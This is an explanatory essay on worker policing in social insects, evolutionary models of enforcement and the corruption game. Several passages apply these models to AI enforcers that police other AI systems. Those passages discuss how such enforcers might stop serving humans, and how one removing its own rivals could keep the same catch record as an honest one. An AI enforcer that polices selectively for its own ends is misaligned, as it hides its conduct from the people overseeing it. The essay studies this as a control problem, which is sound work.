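# Policing in biological collectives and what it implies for AI enforcers

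## What policing means in biology, and why AI enforcers raise the same question

Honeybee workers sometimes eat eggs laid by other workers, a behavior biologists call worker policing. A full-sized colony has tens of thousands of workers and one queen, who lays nearly all the eggs, but workers also have ovaries and a few of them lay eggs. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used enzyme variants that differ between a queen and her daughters to trace the mothers of some 1,950 newly laid male eggs. After allowing for eggs that bees had already removed, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though the data fit anything from about 4% to 14%. Only about 1 in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son.

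It is not obvious why a worker should remove these eggs. Inspecting cells takes effort that she could spend on something else, and the whole colony, including idle workers, shares any benefit of having fewer rival egg-layers. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) makes the general point that policing burdens the individuals who do it, while all the cooperators in the group share the benefit equally. An individual who cooperates but leaves the policing to others is a second-order free rider. Within any one group, these free riders do better than the police, so policing can spread only if enough of the benefit goes to the police or their relatives.

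Policing is any behaviour or mechanism by which members of a group suppress the selfish reproduction or competition of other members. The members may be genes in a genome, cells in a body or animals in a society, and whichever does the policing is the enforcer. The selfish act itself may continue. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) point out that a worker insect can keep laying eggs even though her nestmates eat them and she produces no sons.

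Repression of competition is a broader term than policing. It covers any arrangement that leaves members little to gain by competing within their group, and some of these arrangements need no police. Frank describes insects that carry helpful bacteria and pass them on through their eggs. If the insect sets aside a random sample of the bacteria early in its development, and only that sample can reach the next generation, the remaining bacteria gain nothing by competing and can help their kin in the sample only by helping the insect.

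In evolutionary theory, the fitness of a gene variant is its contribution to later generations. Relatedness, written r, measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene variant. It matters because a variant can spread when its bearers help relatives who also carry it (kin selection), and because close relatives have less to gain from competing with one another. In Frank's models, r is averaged over the whole group, including oneself, so in a group of ten unrelated individuals r is 1/10 rather than zero.

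Biologists care about policing partly because of major evolutionary transitions, in which things that once reproduced independently join into a new unit that reproduces as a whole, as cells did when they formed animals. The parts of such a unit once competed with one another, and often still can.

### Why unmated workers can have sons

The honeybee case depends on how bees, wasps and ants produce males and females. Rönneburg, Taliadoros and colleagues (2025) note in *Genetic mapping in the red mason bee implicates ANTSR* that in every species of their order, the Hymenoptera, females are diploid (they have two sets of chromosomes) and males are haploid (they have one). A fertilised egg, with one set from each parent, normally becomes a female. An unfertilised egg becomes a male, which therefore has a mother but no father.

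The number of chromosome sets determines sex through a genetic switch. In the most common system, complementary sex determination, a single site in the genome has many versions across the population. An egg with two different versions develops as a female, while a haploid egg, which has only one version, develops as a male. Occasionally a fertilised egg receives two identical versions and also becomes a male, usually a sterile one. Inbreeding does harm by making these males more common.

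In honeybees, the gene *csd* determines sex. Otte, Netschitailo and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition of polymorphic Csd proteins determines sex in the honeybee*, found that two different variants of its protein bind to each other in a way that activates them and starts female development, while identical variants bind differently and stay inactive. When the researchers gave haploid males a second, different version of the gene, 31 of 39 produced the female form of a key RNA message, compared with only 1 of 12 males given a second copy of the version they already had. Honeybees are unusual in relying on *csd*. Rönneburg and colleagues traced sex determination in the red mason bee to a different site, *ANTSR*, which also determines sex in the Argentine ant and probably did so in the common ancestor of bees and ants more than 150 million years ago.

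An unfertilised egg makes a male, so a worker honeybee, who cannot mate, can have sons but ordinarily has no daughters. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) report in *Worker policing in the honeybee* that workers' sons are frequent in some species and in others appear only after a colony has lost its queen. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's sons, her brothers, which favours laying. But if the queen has mated with more than two unrelated males, a worker is on average more closely related to her brothers than to other workers' sons, and honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20. So the same bee can gain both by laying eggs and by eating other workers' eggs, and nothing in these comparisons favours holding back from laying.

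### From fair meiosis to mutual policing

Frank traces the idea that groups suppress their own cheats back to Adam Smith. In evolutionary biology, it begins with Egbert Leigh, who wrote in 1971 and 1977 about meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. Meiosis normally gives each chromosome of a pair an equal chance of transmission. A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that spreads by raising its own transmission even when this harms the organism, and some of these elements bias meiosis in their favor. Other genes do worse when they share an egg or sperm with the harmful element, so variants that suppress the bias can spread. Leigh compared the result to "a parliament of genes" that stops small cabals from profiting at the expense of the whole. Meiosis was the only convincing case known at the time, which Frank thinks is why few people saw a general principle in it.

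Richard Alexander supplied a second case in 1979 and 1987 by applying the idea to human societies. In his account, groups that levelled their members' chances to reproduce held together better and so outcompeted other groups. One of his examples was socially imposed monogamy, which evens out the prospects of young men, who are both a society's most divisive members and its warriors. He also considered why anyone would enforce such rules, which is the same puzzle the egg-eating bee raises. He assumed the answer, writing that unity in the larger group "presumably" returns benefits to the people who make and enforce the laws.

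In 1987 the biologist Leo Buss extended the argument to cells within an animal. Lineages of cells can compete to become the animal's eggs and sperm, and Buss suggested that early animals controlled this competition by separating the reproductive cells from the rest early in development. John Maynard Smith disagreed a year later. He argued that an animal's cells should restrain themselves without policing, because they all descend from a single cell and so are almost perfectly related. Their disagreement depended on how often harmful mutations arise inside one body. Later evidence suggests that relatedness is not enough. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) lists many mechanisms by which animal cells suppress cancer, including the self-destruction of damaged cells. This evidence does not settle whether Buss was right about why early animals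 set their reproductive cells apart.

In the same years Francis Ratnieks, building on work by Christopher Starr and by Woyciechowski and Łomnicki, set out the conditions under which insect workers should suppress one another's reproduction. His 1989 experiments with Visscher then showed that honeybee workers discriminate strongly against worker-laid eggs. The known cases now ranged from chromosomes to insect colonies and human law. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, offered one simple model of how fairness evolves among the parts of a group. He concluded that more complex societies require mutual policing as well as the self-restraint that comes with relatedness. By 2003 he considered repression of competition the second major force in the evolution of cooperation, alongside kin selection.

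*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, by Ågren, Davies and Foster, has since made the broadest case, with examples from genomes up to partnerships between species. In a companion post, they recall first thinking that unrelated partners behave well because they are "in the same boat", until their reading changed their minds. If any partners are in the same boat, the genes in a genome are, yet more than half of human DNA arose through the selfish copying of mobile elements.

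Ågren, Davies and Foster define enforcement as any action that evolves, at least in part, to reduce selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance, including rewards and the choice of better partners. Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, wanted to limit the term to manipulation by force and to separate harming from helping. Ågren, Davies and Foster replied that the narrower definition would include predators and parasites, and that a host can favour a good microbe either by feeding it or by poisoning its rivals, with the same evolutionary effect. Egg-eating involves force, so it counts as enforcement under both definitions.

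### Policing that works and policing that stays aligned

A similar problem arises with artificial intelligence. Suppose that many AI systems act with some independence, that some of them act against human interests, and that they are too numerous or too fast for people to watch them all. One remedy is to use AI enforcers, which are AI systems whose task is to detect, exclude or stop other AI systems that act against human interests. These enforcers might well start out aligned, meaning that they do what the people they serve would want. The question is what keeps them aligned once they have the power to shut down other systems. Adding a second layer of AI enforcers to watch the first raises the same question about the second layer.

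Biology is a reasonable place to look for help because its enforcers, such as the bees that eat the eggs, have no supervisor. If policing persists among them, it is because their own gains and losses favour it, and biologists have spent decades working out what these are.

The parallel is imperfect, though, because a policing bee belongs to the colony and shares in its success through her relatives, while humans who rely on AI enforcers stand outside the population that does the policing. In the cases Frank describes where one species benefits from order within another, the beneficiary does its own policing. For example, certain ants grow fungus for food, and mixed strains may compete and reduce the crop. When Bot and colleagues gave ants fungus from other colonies in a 2001 experiment, the ants chewed up some of the foreign strains but never their own. Humans who rely on AI enforcers would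 instead be delegating the policing to members of the population being policed.

Whether policing works is therefore a separate question from whom it serves. Policing is effective to the degree that it makes selfish behaviour fail. Wenseleers and colleagues measure the effectiveness of egg-eating as P = 1 − S, where S is the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid ones. Workers lay 7% of male eggs, but only 0.1% of adult males are workers' sons, so S is (0.1/99.9) ÷ (7/93), or about 0.013, and P is roughly 99%. Policing is aligned when what benefits the enforcer also benefits the group or party it is there to protect.

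A high P does not guarantee that an enforcer is aligned. A worker might eat every egg her sisters lay, as an honest enforcer would, and then lay her own in the empty cells. This is selfish policing, in which an enforcer suppresses its rivals' selfishness while practising the same selfishness itself. Researchers who model human societies call it corruption. An aligned enforcer can also fail. The immune cells of a Tasmanian devil have nothing to gain from a tumour that kills the animal, yet a contagious facial cancer has spread through the species. Ågren and colleagues attribute this to low diversity in the genes that immune systems use to recognise foreign tissue.

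Even the honeybee is a less clear case of alignment than that 99% suggests. Frank's analysis shows that worker policing can spread simply because it shifts reproduction from the workers' sons to the queen's sons, who are more closely related to the policing workers, even if the colony produces no more. Ågren and colleagues likewise allow that some worker policing may be a by-product of competition among workers.

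The colony may still gain, because workers whose eggs never survive might stop laying and put their energy into the colony's work. Frank wrote in 2003 that nobody had shown this happening, but models that Wenseleers and colleagues published in 2004 predict that workers should stop laying if policing is effective enough. According to the University of Sussex, about 99.9% of honeybee workers never try to lay, which fits the prediction but doesn't by itself show that policing is the cause.

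So the answer for bees depends on whose interests we consider. The queen gains because she is more closely related to her sons than to her grandsons. The policing workers gain because the queen's sons are their brothers, while the worker whose eggs they remove loses. AI enforcers, by contrast, are intended from the start to benefit humans. A record of harmful systems caught and stopped is probably the easiest evidence for an operator to collect, but it shows only how effective an enforcer is, since one that was removing its own rivals could have the same record.

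## Mathematical models of when policing spreads

A model of policing has to explain what the police or their relatives gain in return for what the police lose by policing. Workers who eat other workers' eggs may gain simply because closer relatives survive. In other models, the police gain because their group becomes more productive, either at once or after it expels its selfish members. Frank set out these cases in a common notation in 2003, and later authors have mostly asked how much his results depend on his assumptions.

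### Policing that favours closer kin

Frank's model of egg-eating assumes a colony with one queen, in which she and the workers compete only over who produces the males. Each surviving son of a worker takes the place of some number, α, of the queen's sons. A worker who eats another worker's egg therefore gives up one nephew and gains α brothers, and policing spreads if

α × (relatedness to the queen's sons) > relatedness to other workers' sons.

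With random mating, a worker's relatedness to a male in this model equals the chance that she carries a copy of a gene picked at random from him. Males have no father, so every gene in a queen's son came from the queen, and the worker has a 1/2 chance of having inherited the same copy. A gene in another worker's son came from his mother, who got it from either the queen or her own father:

- Half the time it came from the queen, and the policing worker then has a 1/2 chance of carrying the same copy. This contributes 1/4.
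- Half the time it came from his mother's father. He had only one set of chromosomes and gave the same genes to all his daughters, so the policing worker carries the gene if he was her father too. The chance of this is 1/n, where n is the queen's effective mate number (the number of fathers her daughters effectively have). This contributes 1/(2n).

A worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is therefore 1/4 + 1/(2n), which gives the following values:

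| Effective mates (n) | Relatedness to queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Does policing pay when α = 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither gain nor loss |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes |

When each nephew removed is replaced by one brother (α = 1), selection favors policing only if the queen has more than two effective mates. Each further mate makes less difference, because a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons never falls below 1/8. A smaller α makes policing less favorable, because the worker gains fewer brothers for each nephew lost. With ten mates, selection favors policing only if α is above 0.6.

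When α = 1, each worker's son that survives replaces exactly one of the queen's sons, so the colony rears the same number of males however many eggs the workers lay or eat. Higher productivity would be a separate reason to police, and Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004) note in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* that it can make policing worthwhile even when the queen has mated only once. Removing male eggs can also benefit workers in that case if it lets them shift the colony, with little loss, towards rearing more females.

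### Policing that costs the police something

In the egg-eating model, a worker loses nothing by policing. In Frank's more general model, an individual that polices does lose something, and selfishness takes a form that damages the whole group. His example is overgrazing, where an animal that takes more than its neighbours gets a larger share of a pasture that now yields less.

Each individual has two inherited traits. One is a, its investment in policing others, and the other is z, its investment in competing for a larger share. Writing ā and z̄ for the averages in its group, its fitness is

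w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)(z/z̄)] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄].

The factor (1 − ca − dz) is the individual's vigour, which falls by c for each unit of policing and by d for each unit of competing. The middle factor is its share of the group's resources. Policing protects a fraction ā of them, which the members divide equally, and the rest is divided in proportion to how much each member competes, z. The last factor is the group's success, which falls as its members compete, except to the extent that policing stops them.

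If nobody polices and competing does the individual no direct harm (d = 0), the equation reduces to w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄). An individual gains by competing harder than its neighbours, but if they are relatives, they tend to compete harder too, which lowers the group's success. These effects balance at z = 1 − r, where average fitness is 1 − z = r. In a group of ten unrelated individuals, r is 0.1, so competition destroys 90% of what the group could have achieved.

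Now suppose that a mutant does a little policing. For each unit of policing, it loses a fraction c of its fitness, and since that fitness is r, the cost is cr. Each unit of average policing restores 1 − r of the group's success, because that is how much selfishness there is to suppress. However, policing by the mutant and its relatives raises the group's average by only r for each unit they invest, so the benefit that reaches them is r(1 − r). Policing therefore spreads when r(1 − r) > cr, or

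r < 1 − c.

The table below works this through for d = 0 and c = 0.2.

| Relatedness (r) | Fitness without policing | Cost of starting to police (cr) | Benefit of starting to police, r(1 − r) | Fitness under full policing (1 − c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.8 |

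At a relatedness of r = 0.1, policing spreads, and a fully policed group has eight times the fitness of an unpoliced one. At r = 0.9, self-restraint among relatives already gives a group a fitness of 0.9, and full policing would lower it. The model therefore implies, surprisingly, that policing spreads most easily among barely related individuals. Frank assumes here that all individuals are equally strong. When strength varies, he finds that the strongest do most of the policing.

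### Why policing can make individuals more competitive

In Frank's model, policing can make individuals compete more. If competing does not directly harm an individual, one whose efforts mostly fail has no reason to reduce them, and may do best by investing more so that some get past the police. Solving the equation for d = 0, z rises from 1 − r without policing to (1 − r)/r as policing becomes complete. At r = 0.1, this is an increase from 0.9 to 9.

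The group does not suffer while the police are effective. Without policing, however, average fitness in this model is 1 − z̄, which reaches zero when z̄ is 1. Frank compares such a population to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. If policing suddenly stopped, a population adapted to it would do far worse than one that never had it.

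The direct loss of fitness from competing, d, works against this escalation. When d is above zero, all of an individual's competitive effort reduces its fitness, even though policing makes most of that effort useless. Frank found that competition then declines as d rises, and that policing declines with it because there is less to suppress. So whether policing makes individuals less selfish, or only stops their selfishness from working, depends largely on how much fitness they lose in a failed attempt.

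### How much the result depends on its assumptions

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, questioned several features of Frank's model, starting with how much fitness an individual loses by policing. In his equation, the loss is a fraction of the individual's fitness, so it is very small where selfishness has already ruined the group. At r = 0.1, the loss cr is only 0.02. When El Mouden and colleagues removed this effect, policing evolved only at intermediate relatedness.

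A small change to Frank's equation shows how this can happen in a much simpler model than theirs. If policing reduces fitness by a fixed amount c, whatever state the group is in, it spreads from zero only when r(1 − r) > c. With c = 0.2, r has to lie between about 0.28 and 0.72. Above that range, there is too little selfishness for policing to be worthwhile, and below it, too little of the benefit returns to the police and their relatives.

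The difference is largest in big groups of unrelated individuals. In such a group of 100, r is 0.01, so policing could spread at any c below 0.99 under Frank's original equation, but only at c below 0.01 under the modified one. The claim that policing can unite groups of non-relatives therefore depends heavily on whether individuals lose less by policing as their group deteriorates. That seems plausible if the police give up only breeding opportunities that were already worth little, and less plausible if they risk being killed.

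El Mouden and colleagues also questioned the assumption that policing can undo all the damage selfishness does. In Frank's equation, full policing restores the group's success to 1, as if nobody had competed. They found that full policing doesn't evolve if policing can recover only part of the loss. They also found that large groups and competition among relatives make policing less likely. Competition among relatives matters because a well-policed group may produce more offspring, but some of that advantage disappears if the offspring compete mainly with one another for places to live.

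They concluded that policing may be harder to evolve than biologists had thought, but they also found that a population keeps policing more readily than it acquires it. The modified equation behaves the same way, because competition escalates under policing and the police then have more of it to suppress. With r = 0.1 and c = 0.2, policing cannot start from zero, but once it is complete it persists. If this is right, a population's policing may have evolved under different conditions from today's.

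Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, examined how populations would reach the outcomes Frank predicted. Frank's method finds where evolution should end up without following gene variants along the way. Brandvain and Wade tracked one gene that affects competing and another that affects policing, in families of full siblings (r = 1/2) and half siblings (r = 1/4). Like Frank, they found that policing can invade only if c is below 1/2 among full siblings and below 3/4 among half siblings.

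Their analysis also explains why policing seems to defy kin selection. Altruism evolves most easily among close relatives, but policing in Frank's model does best among distant ones, so some biologists had treated the two as alternatives. When Brandvain and Wade held the level of competition fixed, selection between families favoured policing about twice as strongly among full siblings as among half siblings. Policing therefore relies on kin selection too, and low relatedness helps it only by increasing the competition that the police can suppress. Both effects appear in the benefit r(1 − r), where r is the part that returns to the police and 1 − r is the amount of selfishness they can suppress.

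Brandvain and Wade also found that populations can settle well short of Frank's outcomes. Police can coexist stably with "civilians" who do no policing, and highly competitive individuals with less competitive ones. New mutations can eventually move the population out of these states, but they affect competing and policing separately and have to occur in a suitable order. This takes on the order of one over the square of the mutation rate, or roughly ten billion generations at one mutation in 100,000 per generation. Brandvain and Wade doubt that many species last that long. Frank's results are therefore a better guide to the direction of selection than to what biologists should expect in a given species.

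In their model, selection also created no association between competitiveness and policing. Highly competitive individuals were as likely to be police as civilians, so this process does not select the least selfish individuals to be police.

### Ostracism and the second-order free rider

In the models so far, suppressing a selfish act brings an immediate benefit, but punishment often doesn't. If the damage is already done and the punisher is unlikely to meet the offender again, any benefit has to come later and indirectly.

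Frank's ostracism model reduces this problem to two periods. In the first, each individual either cooperates, which lowers its own success by d, or acts selfishly. (The symbol d has a new meaning here.) Cooperators can also give up some of their own success to expel or kill selfish members. Those who remain behave the same way in the second period, and the success of each depends on how cooperative the group has become. K is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

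Without policing, the share of selfish acts settles at 1 − r/[d(1 + r)], or at zero if relatedness is high enough. Starting from that point, policing spreads when

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d),

where c again measures the cost of policing. Policing does better when the future counts for more, when cooperation is expensive and when relatedness is low. If r is at least as large as d, it cannot get started at all, because relatives already cooperate enough to make it a poor investment.

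In a group of ten unrelated individuals, with r = 0.1 and d = 0.3, about 70% of acts are selfish before any policing evolves. If the two periods count equally (K = 1), policing spreads when c is below about 0.29. If the second period counts five times as much, c can be as high as 1.4. Policing can therefore spread even when c is quite high if the group has a long future together.

This leaves the second-order free riders, who share in the improved second period without helping to expel anyone. Policing still spreads in the model because groups with more police do better than groups with fewer, but how much the police themselves benefit depends on r. So Frank claims only that the group's future success "partly overcomes" the problem. It allows some investment in punishment, but in large groups of non-relatives the incentive to leave punishment to others remains strong.

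Coordination may reduce the problem further, at least among humans. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) observe that people often gang up on free riders when punishing them is an efficient way to sustain cooperation. Earlier models had assumed that punishers act without coordinating. Boyd and colleagues found that coordinated punishment can spread even when punishers are rare, which is when a lone punisher faces the worst odds.

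### When policing makes selfishness futile

In Frank's model, competition escalates under policing if individuals lose nothing from a failed attempt. Insect workers usually do lose something, because those who lay eggs tend to stop foraging and caring for the young, so the colony rears fewer of their relatives. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues cite a yellowjacket wasp whose colonies were only 74% as productive after they lost their queen and workers laid eggs as colonies of the same size with a queen.

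In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers and colleagues asked how many workers should lay eggs, given this loss, when other bees destroy a fixed proportion of the eggs. They call it acquiescence when workers don't lay because policing has made laying no longer worthwhile.

Imagine a colony in which no worker lays, and suppose that one of them starts. Let S again be the relative survival of worker-laid eggs, and let q be the queen's output of male eggs relative to that of one laying worker. The worker replaces a fraction S/q of the queen's sons with her own. If she also stops working, and the colony has N workers, she reduces everything it produces by 1/N. Comparing her gain and loss in terms of relatives, Wenseleers and colleagues found that laying does not pay if S is below

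(q/N) × (1 + 4R),

where R is the relatedness between sisters. (They measure relatedness to males on a scale that gives half of Frank's values, which leaves the comparisons between males unchanged.)

A large colony needs more effective policing than a small one to achieve the same restraint. The modelled honeybee colony has 35,000 workers, a queen who lays 25 times as many male eggs as a laying worker, and R = 0.3. The threshold for S is then about 0.0016, so policing has to be 99.8% effective before every worker should give up laying eggs. For a European hornet colony, with about 400 workers, 97.7% is enough, because each hornet's labour makes up a larger part of what her colony produces.

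The model predicts that, without policing, about 56% of honeybee workers and 33% of common wasp workers would lay eggs. The observed figure is below 2% in both species, and Wenseleers and colleagues conclude that policing is probably the reason.

However, the model fits honeybees poorly. The effectiveness of policing calculated from Visscher's egg counts is about 98.7%, below the 99.8% threshold. The predicted share of laying workers drops steeply only near that threshold. At 98.7%, the model still predicts that roughly half of the workers lay eggs, but at most about one in a thousand has active ovaries. Either the egg counts understate how effective policing is, or something outside the model also reduces laying. One candidate is aggression towards laying workers. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues left this out of their own, similar model and acknowledged that it could reduce laying below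 their predictions.

That second model also resolves an apparent contradiction about relatedness. According to one earlier argument, low relatedness should make workers more selfish, so that more of them lay. According to another, it should lead workers to police one another, so that fewer lay. Both effects are real. If productivity in a queenless colony without policing falls in proportion to the share of workers who lay, that share settles at 1 − r, where r is the workers' relatedness. Among full sisters, with r = 3/4, a quarter of the workers should still lay. Higher relatedness therefore reduces laying, but unless the workers are genetically identical, only policing can reduce it to very low levels.

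Both models treat the effectiveness of policing as fixed, although it could change along with the workers' behaviour. Frank describes a scenario from Andrew Bourke in which the two reinforce each other. In a small colony, one worker may dominate her few neighbours and rear sons despite them. As the colony grows, policing becomes more effective, workers invest less in reproducing and more in their tasks, and the colony becomes efficient enough to grow further. If this happens, policing that began by favouring closer kin could later make the colony more productive.

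### When a group counts as adapted

Biologists often treat an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, and some treat an insect colony the same way, as a "superorganism". In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) asked when the mathematics of natural selection justifies this. They start from the Price equation, which divides natural selection into selection between groups and selection within them. In their account, a group counts as adapted only if selection acts to maximise the group's reproductive success.

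They tested this with six links between selection and optimal behaviour. For example, if every group is behaving as well as possible, no rare variant should be able to spread. Conversely, if no gene is changing in frequency and no rare variant could spread, every group should be behaving as well as possible.

All six links hold when the members of each group are genetically identical, because selection then has no differences within the group to act on. None holds in the general case, where members differ genetically and are free to compete. Four hold when competition is completely repressed. Members may then differ genetically, but they all have the same expected success, so there is again no selection within the group.

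The two that fail concern groups that could do better but are not changing. A better way of running the group might require several genetic variants to occur together, and when those variants are rare, they may not end up in the same group. A population of perfectly policed groups can therefore get stuck, even though policing has removed internal competition as an obstacle to improvement.

Later work has questioned how firm this result is. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* distinguishes two ways of understanding the links, with different implications for which groups qualify. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) suggest that the two failures may have arisen because Gardner and Grafen introduced rare individuals into the population. If they had instead introduced a rare group with the improvement already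 in place, as might happen through migration, groups with complete repression of competition might have passed all six tests.

Twyman and Gardner also show that all six links hold for colonies with a single queen and completely sterile workers. If the workers control what the colony does, they must be related to the queen for selection to act on their genes, but even very low relatedness is enough. If workers can reproduce, or if there are several queens, all six links fail. Colonies in which one queen has all the reproductive potential are rare, and researchers have described them only in some stingless bees and ants.

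Taken strictly, this excludes the honeybee, since its workers still lay eggs and a few of their sons survive. But no real species lacks internal competition entirely, so Gardner and Grafen consider the idea of group adaptation useful wherever the remaining competition is negligible. They give honeybee colonies as an example, because worker policing has suppressed competition almost completely.

Gardner and Grafen also conclude that policing is a cause of group adaptation and cannot itself be a group adaptation. If a group becomes adapted only after competition within it has ended, whatever ended that competition must have evolved earlier, for other reasons. Biologists therefore have to explain why workers eat eggs by what the workers and their relatives gain from it, rather than by how it benefits the colony.

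### When a host polices its symbionts

In all of these models, the police belong to the group they police. Frank also considers a host that polices its symbionts, which are organisms such as bacteria that live inside it. Symbionts may compete with one another using resources that would otherwise have benefited the host. The host and symbionts reproduce separately and have separate genes, so the host gains nothing from favouring one symbiont over another as kin. This makes the model the closest of Frank's to the position of humans who want order among AI systems, although the host does its own policing.

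Frank describes two ways for a host to limit this competition. One is to block the harmful behaviour directly. For example, symbionts may disrupt the host's development by moving towards the places from which they can pass to its offspring. A host that controls their movements avoids this damage immediately, so selection can favour such control. If the control works well, the symbionts may eventually evolve to put less effort into getting around it and more into helping the host.

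The other way is to let symbionts compete but remove the advantage of competing, as when an insect passes on a random sample of its bacteria. Over many generations, symbionts should then lose their competitive traits, and may use the freed resources for traits that help the host. But the first host to randomise transmission still carries symbionts that evolved to compete, so it suffers any disadvantage of the change without receiving the benefit.

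Frank concludes that this kind of control can evolve only if groups of hosts compete strongly with one another long enough for their symbionts to evolve. For instance, related hosts might share a population of symbionts for many generations and outcompete groups whose symbionts are more disruptive.

The same delay affects hosts that keep different lineages of symbionts apart, as many organisms do by inheriting some cell components from only one parent. Separation makes the symbionts within each host more closely related, which favours self-restraint, but that restraint takes time to evolve. Frank notes that the host would benefit immediately if separation also kept out harmful parasites that spread when symbionts mix, or if some symbionts competed harder in direct response to genetic diversity around them.

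## Mathematical models of enforcers that break the rules

In Frank's policing equation, the police cannot exempt themselves, because policing restrains their own competition as much as anyone else's. Several later models allow selfish policing, in which enforcers cheat while punishing other cheats. Most of these models also leave out relatedness, so an enforcer gains nothing from its kin's success, and something else has to make up for what it loses by punishing.

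### Cheats that punish other cheats

An altruist who also punishes cheats loses fitness both by helping the group and by punishing. Eldakar and Wilson (2008), in *Selfishness as second-order altruism*, proposed that a cheat can bear the loss from punishing more easily. Their "selfish punisher" exploits altruists and punishes other selfish individuals. Its gains from exploiting altruists help offset the fitness it loses by punishing, and suppressing its rivals leaves more altruists to exploit.

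Selfish punishers also punish one another, so they gain less from selfishness as they become more common. Altruists can therefore coexist with them in a stable mixture. Eldakar and Wilson describe this as a division of labour, in which altruists tolerate some exploitation and selfish punishers restrain other cheats. According to Binghamton University, where Wilson works, the idea came from a study in which the people most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish other cheats.

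In an earlier simulation in *Selfish Punishment* (Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson, 2007), altruism and punishment also became negatively correlated, so the punishers tended to be cheats. But in Brandvain and Wade's model, selection created no association between competitiveness and policing. Whether evolution tends to make cheats into police therefore depends on whether the benefits of cheating help offset the burden of policing.

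Selfish punishment doesn't remove the second-order free-rider problem, because a selfish individual who punishes nobody can exploit the same altruists without the losses that punishing brings. Punishing would be more secure if it brought some further advantage over ordinary cheating, as it does in the next model.

### The corruption game

*Power and Corruption* (Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán, 2011) presents the corruption game. Its enforcers have power in the sense that they lose less than ordinary defectors do when punished for defecting. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) restates the game in a slightly simpler form.

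Players meet in pairs. Each either cooperates or defects, and each either punishes defectors or doesn't, which gives four strategies:

- cooperators, who never punish
- defectors, who never punish
- honest punishers, who cooperate and punish
- corrupt punishers, who defect and punish.

Strategies that earn more than the average become more common, either because their bearers leave more offspring or because others imitate them.

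In the simulations by Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, two cooperators earn 2 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 4, while the cooperator loses 1, and two defectors earn nothing. Punishing someone costs the punisher c = 0.2. An ordinary defector who meets a punisher loses p, and a corrupt punisher who meets another punisher loses q. The simulations covered values of p and q from 1 to 10. With p = 4 and q = 3, the player in each row earns the following from the player in each column:

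| | Cooperator | Defector | Honest punisher | Corrupt punisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Defector | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Honest punisher | 2 | −1.2 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Corrupt punisher | 4 | −0.2 | 1 | −3.2 |

Imagine a population made up almost entirely of corrupt punishers. They keep punishing one another and lose 3.2 at each meeting. A cooperator loses only 1, because nobody has a reason to punish it, so cooperators spread. Once cooperators are common, corrupt punishers do better, since they earn 4 from each cooperator they meet. If x is the share of cooperators, the two strategies earn the same when

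2x − (1 − x) = 4x − 3.2(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.52 and an average payoff of 0.57. An ordinary defector who entered this population would average only 0.19, because it would lose 4 to every corrupt punisher. The corrupt punishers therefore keep ordinary defectors out, and the cooperators survive.

This outcome requires two conditions. Corruption is stable only if p > q + c, because otherwise a corrupt punisher loses more than an ordinary defector does. Cooperators persist alongside corruption only if q + c exceeds 1, the amount a cooperator loses to a defector. If q + c is lower, nobody has a reason to cooperate, even in a population full of punishers. The next table keeps p at 4 and varies q.

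| What a corrupt punisher loses when punished (q) | Share of cooperators | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | None | −0.70 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 52% | 0.57 |
| 4 | Corruption is unstable, and defectors can invade | |

This is why small differences in power can sustain cooperation and large ones cannot. Enforcers who defect need some leniency, or they would do better to defect without punishing others. If they get too much, everyone does best as a corrupt enforcer, which leaves nobody to exploit. Wilkins (2011) concluded in a blog post about the game that societies can tolerate some hypocrisy in their leaders, but not too much.

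The size of the power difference is a slightly misleading measure, though, because a low q, rather than a large difference, eliminates the cooperators. If p rises from 4 to 10 while q stays at 3, the difference grows from 1 to 7, but cooperators still make up 52% of the mixture, because it contains no ordinary defectors for the harsher punishment to affect.

The corrupt society's average payoff is 0.57, well short of the 2 that everyone would earn if all cooperated. When q is below 1.8, the society does worse than a population of defectors, who waste nothing on punishing each other.

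### Paying enforcers to be honest

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that societies should always punish enforcers less than other people. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin later questioned this, citing evidence that corruption in human societies correlates with more crime and less trust. This doesn't show that corruption causes either, but it is the opposite of what the earlier paper's game seemed to predict.

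Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin reexamined honest punishers. When nobody defects, there is nothing to punish, so cooperators and honest punishers both earn 2 in the original game. Punishers can then dwindle by chance until defectors can return. To break the tie, the new model has each non-punishing cooperator give a small amount of its payoff, e = 0.01, to every punisher it meets. Among humans, this could be a little extra status or a tax.

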